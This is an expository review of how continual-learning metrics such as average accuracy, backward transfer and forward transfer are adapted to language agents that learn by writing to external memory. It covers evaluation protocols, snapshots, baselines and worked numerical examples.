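# Forward transfer, backward transfer and forgetting metrics for language agents with external memory

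## Continual-learning metrics and agents that learn by writing to memory

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies systems that learn tasks one after another instead of all at once from a shuffled dataset. For most of the field's history these systems were neural networks, and learning meant adjusting their weights, the numbers that determine how a network turns an input into an output. Because the same weights serve every task, training on a new task can wreck performance on an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, dates the finding to work on sequential network training in 1989. A network can also retain old tasks so strongly that it no longer learns new ones. *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls the tension between these two failures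 the stability-plasticity dilemma.

Since 2025, researchers have also applied continual-learning metrics to language agents. A language agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop, calling tools and reading the results until it finishes the task or fails. Retraining the model after every task would cost too much, so most agents' weights stay fixed during use. Such an agent stores what it learns outside the model, as text or code that it can read later.

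### The performance matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, set out the metrics that research on agents now adapts. Most earlier papers reported only the average score over all tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also wanted to measure how learning one task affected the others.

Their procedure is simple. The learner works through tasks 1 to T in order. After each task the experimenter tests it on all T tasks, including the ones it has not reached yet, with test examples that it never trains on. The scores fill a table with T rows and T columns, the performance matrix R, in which R(i,j) is the score on task j after learning tasks 1 to i. An extra row, b, holds the scores before any learning. The three metrics are then average accuracy (ACC), backward transfer (BWT) and forward transfer (FWT):

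$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R(T,i)$$

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \left[R(T,i) - R(i,i)\right]$$

$$\mathrm{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} \left[R(i-1,i) - b(i)\right]$$

Take three tasks with these invented scores:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any learning (b) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After task 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| After tasks 1 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
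| After tasks 1, 2 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

ACC is the mean of the bottom row, (0.60 + 0.65 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.583. It measures the learner's final performance across all the tasks it has studied, but not how that performance changed along the way.

BWT compares the bottom row with the diagonal, which holds each task's score just after the learner finished it. Task 3 is left out because no task came after it. Task 1 went from 0.70 to 0.60 and task 2 from 0.60 to 0.65, so BWT is (−0.10 + 0.05) / 2 = −0.025. Later learning lowered scores on the earlier tasks by an average of 2.5 percentage points.

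FWT uses the scores one step above the diagonal, which are the learner's scores on each task immediately before it starts that task. It is the average of these scores after subtracting b, the untrained learner's score on the same task. The learner scored 0.25 on task 2 against a baseline of 0.20, and 0.20 on task 3 against 0.10, so FWT is (0.05 + 0.10) / 2 = +0.075. Earlier tasks therefore raised its starting score on a new task by an average of 7.5 percentage points. This version of FWT measures only the starting score, so if a learner began task 3 no better than an untrained one but mastered it in half the usual time, task 3 would still add nothing to FWT.

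The averages also hide changes on individual tasks. A BWT of −0.025 is close to zero, but task 1 lost ten points and a gain on task 2 offset half of that loss. None of the three formulas uses the 0.75 that task 1 reached halfway through, so researchers often add a forgetting measure, the drop from the best earlier score to the current one. To measure learning speed, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest testing more often than once per task, which adds rows to the table so that each column traces a learning curve.

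Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments show how severe forgetting can be in a network. One set of 20 tasks used images of handwritten digits, rotated by a different fixed angle for each task. A plain network that made five passes over each task in turn ended with an average accuracy of 0.43 and a BWT of −0.40. A single network of the same kind reached 0.89 when trained on shuffled data. Their proposed method also reached 0.89, with a BWT of −0.02, by keeping some old examples and correcting any weight update that would raise the error on them. They call these stored examples an "episodic memory", which could be confused with the memory of the agents below, but the examples are only a training aid, and everything the network has learned is still in its weights.

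### An agent that learns by writing

In a memory-based agent the store itself carries the learning. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, describe a cycle that fits most such systems. For an agent, a "task" in the matrix becomes a task family, a set of similar problems such as "put a clean object somewhere", and each single problem is an instance. The agent meets instances in a sequence, the task stream. At step t it has a memory state M(t) and receives an instance x(t). Then:

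1. It retrieves items from M(t) that look relevant to x(t).
2. It builds a prompt from the instance and the retrieved items. Call the retrieved part the context, C(t).
3. The fixed model acts on x(t) and C(t), usually through a series of tool calls.
4. Feedback f(t) comes back: a mark of success or failure, an error message, or whatever the environment returns.
5. An update rule turns M(t), the instance, the action and the feedback into M(t+1).

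In many systems the same LLM also writes to memory in step 5, choosing what to record and how to phrase it. An LLM that solves problems well can still write poor notes, which make the memory less useful.

Suppose the first instance is "put a clean mug on the desk". The agent carries a mug straight to the desk, and the environment returns a failure. The agent writes a note that it should have washed the mug. When the next instance is "put a clean plate on the table", retrieval adds the note to the prompt, and the agent goes to the sink first, although the model itself has not changed.

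*Memento-Skills* (2026) puts this in one formula. Write s for the current situation, a for an action and c for an item in memory:

$$\pi(a \mid s, M_t) = \sum_{c \in M_t} \mu(c \mid s, M_t)\; p_{\mathrm{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$$

Here μ is the probability that retrieval picks item c, and p is the probability that the fixed LLM takes action a after reading that item. The agent's behaviour π is the average of p over items, weighted by μ. Learning never changes p for a given situation and item. New entries change π by changing which items retrieval can pick. An item with a retrieval probability of zero therefore has no effect on the agent's behaviour, however good the item is.

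Experimenters can fill in a performance matrix for an agent of this kind because nothing in the matrix requires weights. *LifeMem* (2026) includes one for Synapse, an agent design that stores trajectories, running on GPT-4o-mini through nine benchmarks in a row. The first is ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text. Synapse scored 48.51 on ALFWorld after learning on it, 50.75 after the second benchmark, and 44.78 after all nine. This is the same pattern as task 1 in the invented table, and it contributes −3.73 points to BWT.

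The formulas have begun to vary between papers, though, so "FWT" can refer to different quantities. *LifeMem* divides each change by an earlier score, so it reports a fall from 77.08 to 75.00 on a web-browsing benchmark as −2.70 percent rather than −2.08 points. *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (Cai, Hao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 2017 formula for BWT but measures forward transfer at a different moment and against an agent without prior experience, one of several baselines now in use.

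### What the agent writes down

Four forms of memory come up again and again. The household example can illustrate all of them.

- A raw trajectory is the full record of one attempt: "went to shelf, took mug, went to sink, washed mug, went to desk, put mug on desk, success". Memento, one such system, stores records like this and, as *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) points out, leaves it to the LLM to draw the lesson when it reads them.
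- A distilled insight is a short general statement: "If the request mentions a clean object, wash it before placing it." ExpeL extracts insights from both successes and failures and, according to *Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), retrieves them together with similar past experiences.
- A workflow is a procedure with blanks: "To put a clean [object] on [place]: find [object], wash it at the sink, carry it to [place], put it down." Agent Workflow Memory builds these from successful attempts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) lists the parts of an entry as triggers, steps and parameter slots.
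- A skill is a packaged procedure that the agent can load or run when it needs it, for instance a function `clean_and_place(object, place)`. Voyager stores skills as executable code. Anthropic's Agent Skills format, which *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes as a standardised way to represent reusable experience, can hold written instructions too.

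The boundaries between memory, skills and rules are loose, and *Experience Compression Spectrum* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats them as points on a single axis of increasing compression. Compression involves a trade-off, according to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026). A detailed record preserves the evidence but helps only when the new problem matches it closely, while an abstract rule applies widely but does widespread harm if it is wrong. An agent that once succeeded by accident may record what it did as a strategy.

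The form in which an agent stores its experience affects its transfer scores. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) compares trajectories, workflows, summaries and insights in coding agents on six benchmarks, and insights have the highest average score. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) isolates the effect of form more cleanly. It turns the same past runs into either cleaned-up workflow notes or a standard skill file, and adds a third condition with no prior experience. Any difference between the first two conditions must come from how the agent stores the experience. A transfer score for a memory-based agent therefore measures the combination of a model, a storage format and a retrieval rule.

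### What changes when the weights stay fixed

Dong and colleagues conclude that the classical metrics need adapting for agents that learn by writing to memory, because these agents differ from a network in training.

The most obvious difference is that a language agent starts out competent. An untrained network choosing among ten digits is right about one time in ten, and nearly all its accuracy above that comes from the training under study. An LLM has already learned a great deal in pretraining. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Dong and colleagues measured 81.8 percent for Qwen3-8B and 95.0 percent for MiniMax-M2.7 without memory, and 90.9 and 97.7 percent with the best memory method they tried. MiniMax-M2.7 had the higher final score but gained only 2.7 points, against 9.1 for Qwen3-8B, and could not have gained more than 5. (The method also allows several attempts per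 problem, so part of both gains may come from retrying and not from memory.) *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) addresses the problem by building six domains around hidden structure that a model could not have picked up in pretraining. Otherwise, a stronger model that learns nothing might score better than a weaker one that learns.

An experimenter can save a snapshot of a memory store, which is a collection of files or database entries, let the agent work for another month, and then restore the snapshot exactly. Experimenters can save and restore network weights too, but a person can also read a memory store and delete a single entry without changing the rest. Nobody can do that with weights. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) raises the question of where exactly in the weights a user's birthday would be. Copying a store also gives another agent what the first one learned over a month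 in the time it takes to copy a folder. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), other models receive frozen stores, which they can read but not write to, and each model's score is compared with its own score without memory.

Forgetting in a neural network comes from its shared weights, but a memory-based agent can keep adding entries without overwriting old ones for as long as it has disk space. Many systems still overwrite by design, because they ask the LLM to revise and condense its notes as it goes, and the results can be poor. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports 43.2 percent accuracy for an agent that rewrote its notes in place, 50.0 percent for one that only appended new notes, and 76.6 percent for one that kept its raw trajectories and condensed nothing. Stopping the rewriting recovered only about 7 of the 33 missing points, so most of the loss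 came from condensing at all. In the coding result, by contrast, insights did best, most likely because the better form depends on how closely the new problems resemble the old ones.

The last difference is retrieval, which reintroduces a kind of forgetting. An LLM can read only a limited amount at once, so as the store grows, old and new experiences compete for a fixed space in the prompt. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) argue in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* that this competition moves the bottleneck from updating parameters to accessing memory. An unchanged entry can stop helping the agent because newer entries outrank it in the search results, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls functional forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes how stale and low-quality entries accumulate until they dominate the search results, so that deleting some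 of them can improve the agent.

How fast scores fall as material ages depends heavily on the system. *Route to Remember* (2026) compares ways of remembering material from past sessions. When the system learned by updating weights, the score fell from 59.9 to 32.4 by age 80. When it fetched the five best-matching entries from a store, the score fell from 47.8 to 40.1. Keeping raw dialogue in the prompt worked until the relevant session no longer fit, and then the score collapsed. These tests measure recall, not skill at a job, so the figures may not carry over to agents that act. Still, a lower score on an old task family may mean that a network has lost the knowledge, whereas an agent with a memory store often still has the entry and could retrieve it with a better search.

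All this makes it hard to predict what an agent might be able to do later. A safety test on release day covers the agent only with the memory it has that day. After six months of use, its memory will have changed even though its weights are the same. Overall benchmark scores do not solve this problem. *Continual Learning Exam* ran 17 agent configurations with fixed weights through ladders of professional assignments, and the best, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the levels. That figure alone does not separate what the model could do at the start from what it learned along the way.

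Even a direct comparison with a memory-free agent, the same model with no stored experience, can mislead. Dong and colleagues tested a memory system called G-Memory on APIBench, a benchmark of calls to other software. Memory raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 64.5 to 80.8 percent while it worked through the task stream. This gain did not carry over to held-out instances, which never enter the memory. On those, the model scored 67.5 percent with the finished store and 67.8 percent without any memory. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) reports a test on a stream of research tasks about energy systems. Memory cards matched to the task raised the score of Anthropic's Sonnet by 14.7 points over a run without memory, but shuffled cards raised it by 14.9, so the relevance of the stored content does not explain the gain.

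Lopez-Paz and Ranzato designed their metrics to measure whether a network keeps what it has learned and uses it on other tasks. Someone worried about a deployed agent instead wants to know which of these metrics, if any, help to judge what the agent could become able to do through use.

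## Filling in the performance matrix when the learner is a memory store

Backward and forward transfer are computed from the matrix R, so they can be no more reliable than the test scores in it. With a neural network, the experimenter can pause training, run the tests and resume, because testing doesn't change the weights. But an agent with a memory store normally learns from every problem it attempts, including test problems unless the experimenter prevents it.

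### Freezing the memory for each test

Suppose a household agent's task stream covers three task families: cleaning objects, heating objects and finding objects. Before the agent starts, the experimenter sets aside a held-out test of, say, 100 instances for each family. Then:

1. Test the memory-free agent on all three held-out tests. This gives row b.
2. Run the agent through the cleaning part of the stream with its memory switched on.
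3. Save a snapshot of the memory.
4. Block writing but leave retrieval on, and test the agent on all three held-out tests. The three average scores are row 1: R(1,1), R(1,2) and R(1,3).
5. Throw away everything the test runs produced, restore the snapshot, allow writing again and continue with heating. Repeat steps 3 to 5 after each family.

Restoring the snapshot can matter even if step 4 blocked writing, because some stores change when the agent reads them. For example, some rank entries by how recently the agent used them.

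If the experimenter forgets to block memory writes during testing, each test can change later scores. Forward transfer to the third family uses R(2,3), the score on finding objects before the agent has studied that family. But the agent already attempted the same 100 finding instances when the experimenter filled in row 1, and with writing on, it has notes on all of them. R(2,3) then mostly measures that practice, which the formula counts as transfer from cleaning and heating. Each new row also gives the agent more practice on the old families, which distorts backward transfer and can hide forgetting. Even within a single cell, the memory changes between the first test instance and the hundredth, so the score depends on the order of the instances.

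Some experimenters deliberately leave memory writing on during testing. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) uses a streaming protocol: the agent attempts each test task with the memory built from all the previous ones, and the record of its attempt goes into memory before the next task. Each score is fair because the agent has not seen the task before, and together the scores show how performance changes as the agent works. They do not fill a row of R, because each score belongs to a different memory state.

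*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) calls the frozen arrangement offline and the streaming one online. It uses the offline arrangement for the benchmarks Mind2Web and MemoryCode, and the online one for VitaBench 2.0. Usually the benchmark determines which arrangement is used. *MemTools* (2026) argues that researchers need to separate the test protocol from the dataset to see how the timing of memory operations affects a method. Otherwise, a method may do well on one benchmark and badly on another because the two let it write to memory at different times.

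### Old instances and new ones

To test whether an agent can still handle tasks with clean objects after a month of other work, an experimenter can give it an instance it has already solved or a new one from the same family. These are very different tests for a memory-based agent. If it has already solved "put a clean mug on the desk", retrieval may return the full record of that attempt, and the agent only has to copy it. A perfect score would then not show whether the agent can do the same task with a plate. A held-out instance requires something more general than a stored answer.

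Recall of a stored answer can still be worth measuring, though it is a mistake to report it as reusable learning. It shows whether the agent can find a particular record among thousands of newer ones, and the same problem does recur in some jobs.

*SWE-Bench-CL* (Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal, 2025) tests on repeated instances. It arranges 273 GitHub issues (bug reports and feature requests) from eight Python projects into eight sequences, and each issue counts as a "task" in the matrix. After each new issue, the agent retakes every issue it has already seen. The proposed memory stores a summary of each problem and its solution, and searches these summaries using the text of the current problem. On a retest, the closest match should be the agent's summary of that same issue. A fall in the score would therefore mostly mean that the search no longer finds that summary, or that other retrieved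 summaries interfere.

Joshi and colleagues use this matrix to define average accuracy, forward transfer and backward transfer much as the 2017 formulas do, and they add forgetting, learning-curve area and a measure of tool-use efficiency. Their forgetting formula takes the best score on issue j from stages 1 to j of the sequence, whereas the usual version takes the best score after the agent has learned issue j. Retests of issue j only begin at stage j, so stages 1 to j contain only one retest score, R(j,j), and forgetting becomes backward transfer with the sign flipped. Their composite score subtracts forgetting and adds backward transfer, so it counts the same loss twice.

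Joshi and colleagues did not report a filled matrix because their full evaluation was still under way. In a pilot they call inconclusive, which used the standard SWE-Bench test software, pass rates were mostly below 8.5 percent, and memory either made no difference or lowered them slightly. The software did not fit the rearranged issues, and the resulting failures probably filled the memory with bad examples.

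*PlugMem* (2026) comes closer to a held-out test. It uses WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites whose requests are generated from fill-in-the-blank templates. The agent may write to memory on one instance of each template and is tested on the rest. However, writing is only "largely disabled" during the test. The experimenters also add a small number of human demonstrations to the memory beforehand, so an improvement could come from those as well as from the agent's own experience. *Harness the Memory* (2026) is stricter about overlap on one of its benchmarks. It fills each method's store once, from a fixed pool of past solutions and failures, after removing anything that also appears in the hard test set. This gives a score without that overlap, but only for one memory state, which is one row of the matrix, so it cannot show change over time.

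In *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025), an agent works through tasks in a strict order: 500 on databases, 500 on an operating system and 396 on a knowledge graph. Its most recent successful trajectories, up to 64 of them, are added to the prompt, and its score is the share of tasks it solves. On the database tasks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.19 with no past trajectories and 0.78 with 64. On the operating-system tasks, its score rose from 0.43 with none to 0.50 with 4 or 16, then fell to 0.44 with 64. These results compare agents with and without memory on instances they had not yet seen. The main experiments do not measure backward transfer or forgetting, because the agent never returns to an earlier task to be scored again.

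### What belongs in the snapshot

A snapshot should save the learner's whole state. A workable rule is that this state includes anything one run can change and a later run can use, whatever the developers call it. The memory module is part of it, but an agent that can use a computer may also leave a script in its working folder, edit the file that holds its own instructions, install a tool or write a new skill.

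Suppose the agent writes a useful script while learning family 4, and the experimenter then tests the snapshot from family 2. If the snapshot contains only the memory database, the script is still in the folder, and the scores in row 2 reflect something the agent learned two families later. If the experimenter instead runs the tests on a fresh machine, the script is unavailable for every row, and the agent appears to have forgotten what it knew.

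The environment must be reset for each task, while the memory carries over. Zheng and colleagues delete each task's database tables when the task ends, and destroy and rebuild the simulated computer for each operating-system task. To save time, they keep one database server running through the whole evaluation. Deleting the tables removes the ordinary traces of a task, but if the agent had permission to change the server itself, for example by saving a function there, that change could persist into the next task.

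A poor reset also distorts the memory-free baseline. Suppose an agent scores 62 with its memory and would score 50 with no stored experience. The experimenter switches off the memory module but leaves a file of old notes in the workspace, and the "memory-free" agent reads it and scores 58. The measured gain is then 4 points, when the true gain is 12. Measured forward transfer also shrinks if it subtracts the same baseline. In a safety assessment, underestimating the gain is worse than overestimating it, because the agent appears to learn little from use.

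The leftovers can also hurt the baseline and so exaggerate the gain. Joshi and colleagues put an unrelated issue and its solution in front of the real problem, and the models' answers changed substantially. On their similarity measure, where 0 means no change, the average distance from the clean answer was about 0.45. Some of that distance may be ordinary variation between runs of the same model, since they compared each altered answer with a single clean run, but the result still suggests that irrelevant material can do harm.

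*DreamBench-SWE* (2026) defines its memory-free condition as one with no reads from or writes to external memory. This rules out use of the memory module but may not rule out access to a stray file. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) requires a fuller reset, in which every memory-free run gets a new temporary workspace and a new session, and shares no history folder, cache or memory area with any other run. The rules also cover project notes that the harness, the software that runs the agent's loop, loads automatically. The experimenters collect logs and results but feed nothing back into later runs. Only the login credentials for the model may carry over.

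A leak matters most on a benchmark like *Continual Learning Bench*, which compares agents that keep their state with agents that do not. Its tasks share a hidden structure, which in the software domain includes the layout of the codebase. A leftover file describing that layout would give the stateless agent information it is supposed to lack.

### How many runs a matrix takes

With 20 task families and 100 held-out instances per family, each cell needs 500 agent runs if every test is repeated five times to account for variation between runs. The 20 × 20 matrix has 400 cells, so filling it takes 200,000 runs. Row b adds another 10,000, and the agent also has to work through the stream.

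At five minutes a run, 200,000 runs would take one machine nearly two years. But with the memory frozen, the test runs are independent, so 100 machines could finish them in about a week, although the stream itself has to run in order.

Most experimenters will want to test less. These are some of the options for the same 20 families, leaving out row b:

| Design | Cells | Agent runs | What it misses |
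|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 400 | 200,000 | – |
| Only families already learned | 210 | 105,000 | Forward transfer |
| All families, after every fifth one | 80 | 40,000 | Most scores taken just after learning |
| Only the cells that ACC, BWT and FWT use | 58 | 29,000 | Peaks and dips along the way |
| Each family just after learning it and again five families later | 35 | 17,500 | Slower or faster forgetting |
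| One recurring test task | 20 | 10,000 | Every other family |

The 58-cell design is efficient for anyone who only wants the three classical averages, since it needs only the diagonal, the bottom row and the cells one step above the diagonal. It cannot detect a family whose score collapsed halfway through and then recovered. Testing after every fifth family records some of these changes, but only families 5, 10, 15 and 20 are scored immediately after the agent learns them, so the other 16 have no proper baseline for backward transfer. SeqMem-Eval approximates backward transfer with a fixed time horizon, which gives every family the same delay before its retest. PATH-Bench follows one recurring test task.

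Reusing the same instances for testing does not necessarily save money. SWE-Bench-CL requires the agent to retake every seen issue after each new one, which comes to 5,359 attempts for its 273 issues, even if each test is run only once.

Cutting repeats is probably the worst way to save runs. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tables, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 0.75 on the database tasks with 16 past trajectories. In another, it scores 0.61 with what looks like the same configuration. Testing one snapshot five times shows how much the agent's behaviour varies while the memory stays fixed, but a second pass through the stream could produce a different memory. Building the memory five times and testing each build once takes the same 200,000 test runs. If the stream has 100 instances per family, the four extra builds add 8,000 runs, or 4 percent.

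### A partly filled matrix

*LifeMem* skips some evaluations in its matrix for Synapse, the agent design that stores trajectories. The matrix covers nine datasets and has scores in 32 of the 45 cells on or below the diagonal. After each of three datasets, the experimenters tested the agent only on the one it had just learned. They filled the whole diagonal and bottom row, which is enough to compute backward transfer. The 2017 version of forward transfer can't be computed because there are no scores above the diagonal. *LifeMem* tests transfer separately, on two tasks that it leaves out of the stream.

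The intermediate cells are worth filling in. On ALFWorld, Synapse fell from 48.51 to 40.30 after the sixth dataset, then recovered to 44.78 by the end. Backward transfer uses only the first and last of these scores, so it misses more than half of the fall.

The test instances are held out from the stream. But the stream consists of recorded trajectories, some from existing datasets and the rest from GPT-4.1, while the agent under test runs on GPT-4o-mini. This makes the memory easy to build, but it also means the matrix measures how an agent uses experience supplied to it. An agent that had to learn from its own attempts might have collected much worse trajectories.

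Written out, the relative version of backward transfer that *LifeMem* uses is:

$$\mathrm{BWT}_{\mathrm{rel}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \frac{R(T,i) - R(i,i)}{R(i,i)}$$

The −2.70 percent on the web-browsing benchmark, MiniWoB++, is (75.00 − 77.08) / 77.08. That test has 48 instances, so the agent solved just one fewer the second time, 36 instead of 37.

Dividing by the first score makes backward transfer very sensitive when that score is low. Synapse scored 3.97 on Mind2Web, or 10 of 252 instances. Mind2Web comes last in the stream, so it does not count toward backward transfer. If it had come earlier, losing two of those ten instances would have counted as −20 percent, although the score would have fallen by only 0.8 points. Losing two instances on MiniWoB++ would have counted as −5.4 percent. If the first score is zero, the formula is undefined.

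This affects the published results. With GPT-4o-mini, AutoSkill, a method that extracts skills from successful runs, has a relative backward transfer of −8.54 percent, which suggests more forgetting than Synapse's −7.04 percent. Nearly all of AutoSkill's figure comes from ALFWorld, where it fell from 27 to 9 solved instances out of 134, a change of −66.65 percent. Converting the same results back into percentage points gives an average loss of about 2.0 points for AutoSkill and 3.1 for Synapse, which reverses the order.

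Each version has some merit. Going from 27 solved instances to 9 means losing two thirds of an ability, but the plain difference is 18, the same as going from 127 to 109. Publishing the raw scores alongside the average would let readers calculate both versions.

LifeMem's main stream presents the datasets one after another, so "after ALFWorld" refers to a definite moment. A deployed agent's tasks are usually more mixed. *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* introduces AgentMemoryBench, which also allows interleaved streams and has five evaluation modes that measure improvement, retention, forgetting, generalisation and the resolution of conflicting knowledge. In an interleaved stream no family has a clear finishing point, so each row of R has to represent an amount of experience, such as 200 more instances, instead of a completed family.

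Knowledge that conflicts with earlier tasks is harder to fit into the matrix. If a shop changes its refund policy, an agent that correctly updates its notes will start to fail the old test questions unless the experimenter also updates the answers. Those failures lower the backward transfer score as if the agent had forgotten the policy.

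## Forward transfer and the baseline it is measured against

Even with a correctly filled matrix, an experimenter needs a baseline to show that earlier experience helped an agent with a new task family. The baseline is how well the agent would have done without that experience. Researchers have set it in different ways, and they use the name "forward transfer" for at least five quantities. The same agent can do well on some of these and badly on others.

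### Five quantities with one name

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) measure forward transfer as the average of R(i−1,i) − b(i), where R(i−1,i) is the learner's score on task i just before starting it and b(i) is the untrained score. They did not expect much positive transfer in their own experiments because their networks could receive only a task's number as its description. They suggested that a paragraph explaining the task could make such transfer possible. A language agent always gets such a description, and its b(i), the score of the agent without memory, is often already high.

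*Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) keeps this comparison but scores a language model by the logarithm of its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Lower scores are better, so the formula subtracts in the opposite order. On a log scale, a fall in perplexity from 40 to 20 counts the same as a fall from 20 to 10, and the result cannot be sensibly compared with percentage points of accuracy.

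Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past*, wait until the learner has finished the task. They then compare it with a separate model that trained on that task alone. If S(i) is the separate model's score, which is the within-task baseline, then:

$$\mathrm{FWT}_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} \left[R(i,i) - S(i)\right]$$

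A negative value means that the earlier tasks got in the way of learning the new one. This version also has a convenient property. On its first task a continual learner has no history, so apart from chance it should score the same as a separate model. Forward and backward transfer then account for the whole difference between one continual learner and a set of separate models:

$$\mathrm{ACC} - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} S(i) = \frac{T-1}{T}\left(\mathrm{FWT}_{\text{within}} + \mathrm{BWT}\right)$$

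Pan and colleagues' results on six image-recognition tasks fit this well. Separate networks averaged 73.6 percent. VCL with a set of saved examples, one of the continual methods they tested, had a forward transfer of +1.8 and a backward transfer of −9.2. Five sixths of the sum is −6.2, so the predicted final average is 67.4, which matches the reported figure. Their own method, FROMP, had +6.1 and −2.6, for a predicted average of 76.5 and an actual one of 76.2. The 2017 version of forward transfer can't be combined with backward transfer in this way, because it uses a score from before the learner has studied the task.

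Another option is to take the score after learning and subtract the score of a learner with no experience:

$$\mathrm{FWT}_{\text{gain}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} \left[R(i,i) - b(i)\right]$$

Cai and colleagues also use an agent without prior experience as their baseline. For a memory-based agent, the difference from this baseline is the gain from memory, which includes everything the agent learned from the target family itself. On the embodied-action tasks in *LifeMem*, ReAct, an agent loop without a memory store, averaged 10.62, while Synapse averaged 40.02 and AutoSkill 12.36. Synapse's store was clearly useful, but Synapse had already learned from tasks of the same kind, so its gain of about 29 points is not evidence that experience carried over from a different family. An agent with memory also reads a longer prompt and may use more computation during the test, and *Memory-Centric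 Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls for ruling out both before crediting a gain to learning.

One version has no baseline. Kumar, Chatterjee and Rai (2019), in *Bayesian Structure Adaptation for Continual Learning*, take it from *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* (2018). It is the mean of all the scores above the diagonal, which are the scores on tasks that the learner has not yet reached:

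$$\mathrm{FWT}_{\text{above}} = \frac{2}{T(T-1)}\sum_{i<j} R(i,j)$$

Kumar and colleagues measured forward transfer as the raw score on a task not yet studied, using images of handwritten digits with the pixels rearranged differently for each task. All five methods they compared scored 0.1, the same as guessing among ten digits, and they concluded that the metric was not very useful there. With a pretrained model, the raw score can be high even when nothing has transferred. If the memory-free agent solves 54 percent of the instances in every family, it scores 0.54, and so does an agent with a large memory store that makes no difference to its success rate. The score mostly reflects what the model could do before it learned anything. *CoDe-LoRA* (2026), which trains small sets of added weights in language models, also calls the raw score on an unstudied task forward transfer, but it compares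 that score with the untrained model's, so readers can calculate the difference.

The strangest version comes from *Beyond Static Models* (2026), which takes the score before training on a task and subtracts the score of a model that trained only on that task:

$$\mathrm{FWT}_{\text{mixed}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} \left[R(i-1,i) - S(i)\right]$$

Forward transfer will nearly always be negative when it compares a learner that has not studied the task with one that has. *Beyond Static Models* treats a positive value as a sign that earlier knowledge speeds up adaptation. But even a value of zero would be remarkable, because the learner would have matched one trained on the task without any such training itself.

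These versions can give very different results for the same learner. In the invented three-task matrix from the first section, the learner scored 0.20 on task 2 before any learning, 0.25 just before starting the task, and 0.60 just after finishing it. On task 3, its scores at the same points were 0.10, 0.20, and 0.50. For this example, we also assume that separate learners reach 0.55 on task 2 and 0.60 on task 3.

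| What the formula compares | Calculation | "Forward transfer" |
|---|---|---|
| Score before studying the task, minus untrained score | (0.05 + 0.10) / 2 | +0.075 |
| Score after studying the task, minus separate learner's score | (0.05 − 0.10) / 2 | −0.025 |
| Score after studying the task, minus untrained score | (0.40 + 0.40) / 2 | +0.40 |
| Mean above the diagonal, no baseline | (0.25 + 0.10 + 0.20) / 3 | 0.183 |
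| Score before studying the task, minus separate learner's score | (−0.30 − 0.40) / 2 | −0.35 |

(Some researchers instead define forward transfer as a difference between the areas under two learning curves, which brings in learning speed.)

### An experiment with pairs of task families

*When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, published in April 2026, contains enough raw scores to check how much the baseline matters for real agents. Hu and colleagues ran an agent built on the LLM Qwen-Plus through two task families in a row, starting with an empty memory. The agent attempted 200 instances in each phase. Before each attempt, it searched its memory using BM25, which ranks entries by the words they share with the query, and added what it found to the prompt. Afterwards, it stored the experience whether or not it had succeeded. Hu and colleagues tested the agent on 100 held-out instances per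 family and averaged two runs.

They used one pair of families from ALFWorld and one from BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows short written instructions. In each pair, A is the easier family and B the harder, judged by the share of test instances that the memory-free agent solves.

| | Family A | Memory-free score | Family B | Memory-free score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | "Put X in Y" | 95 | "Put a clean X in Y" | 54 |
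| BabyAI | Go to an object, pick one up, or open a door | 70 | Find an object | 49 |

Their forward transfer is the within-task version. If Acc is the score on the held-out test and ∅ is an empty store, then:

$$\mathrm{FWT}(A \to B) = \mathrm{Acc}_B(\varnothing \to A \to B) - \mathrm{Acc}_B(\varnothing \to B)$$

Both agents read items retrieved from memory, so the effect of having a longer prompt should mostly cancel out. But by the time of the test, the agent that learned from both families has attempted 400 instances, while the agent that learned only from B has attempted 200. A positive result therefore means that adding experience on A is better than adding none. It does not show whether another 200 instances of B would have helped more.

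Hu and colleagues compared four memory designs:

- Raw trajectories. The agent stores the full record of each attempt, typically 20 to 50 turns, and retrieves one.
- Bundled insights. The LLM distils each attempt into about three pieces of general advice, stores them as a single entry under the task instruction, and retrieves one bundle.
- Separate insights. Each piece of advice becomes its own entry, with a description of when to use it, and the agent retrieves the best three.
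- Re-queried insights. The agent stores advice separately in the same way, but searches again every four steps during the attempt.

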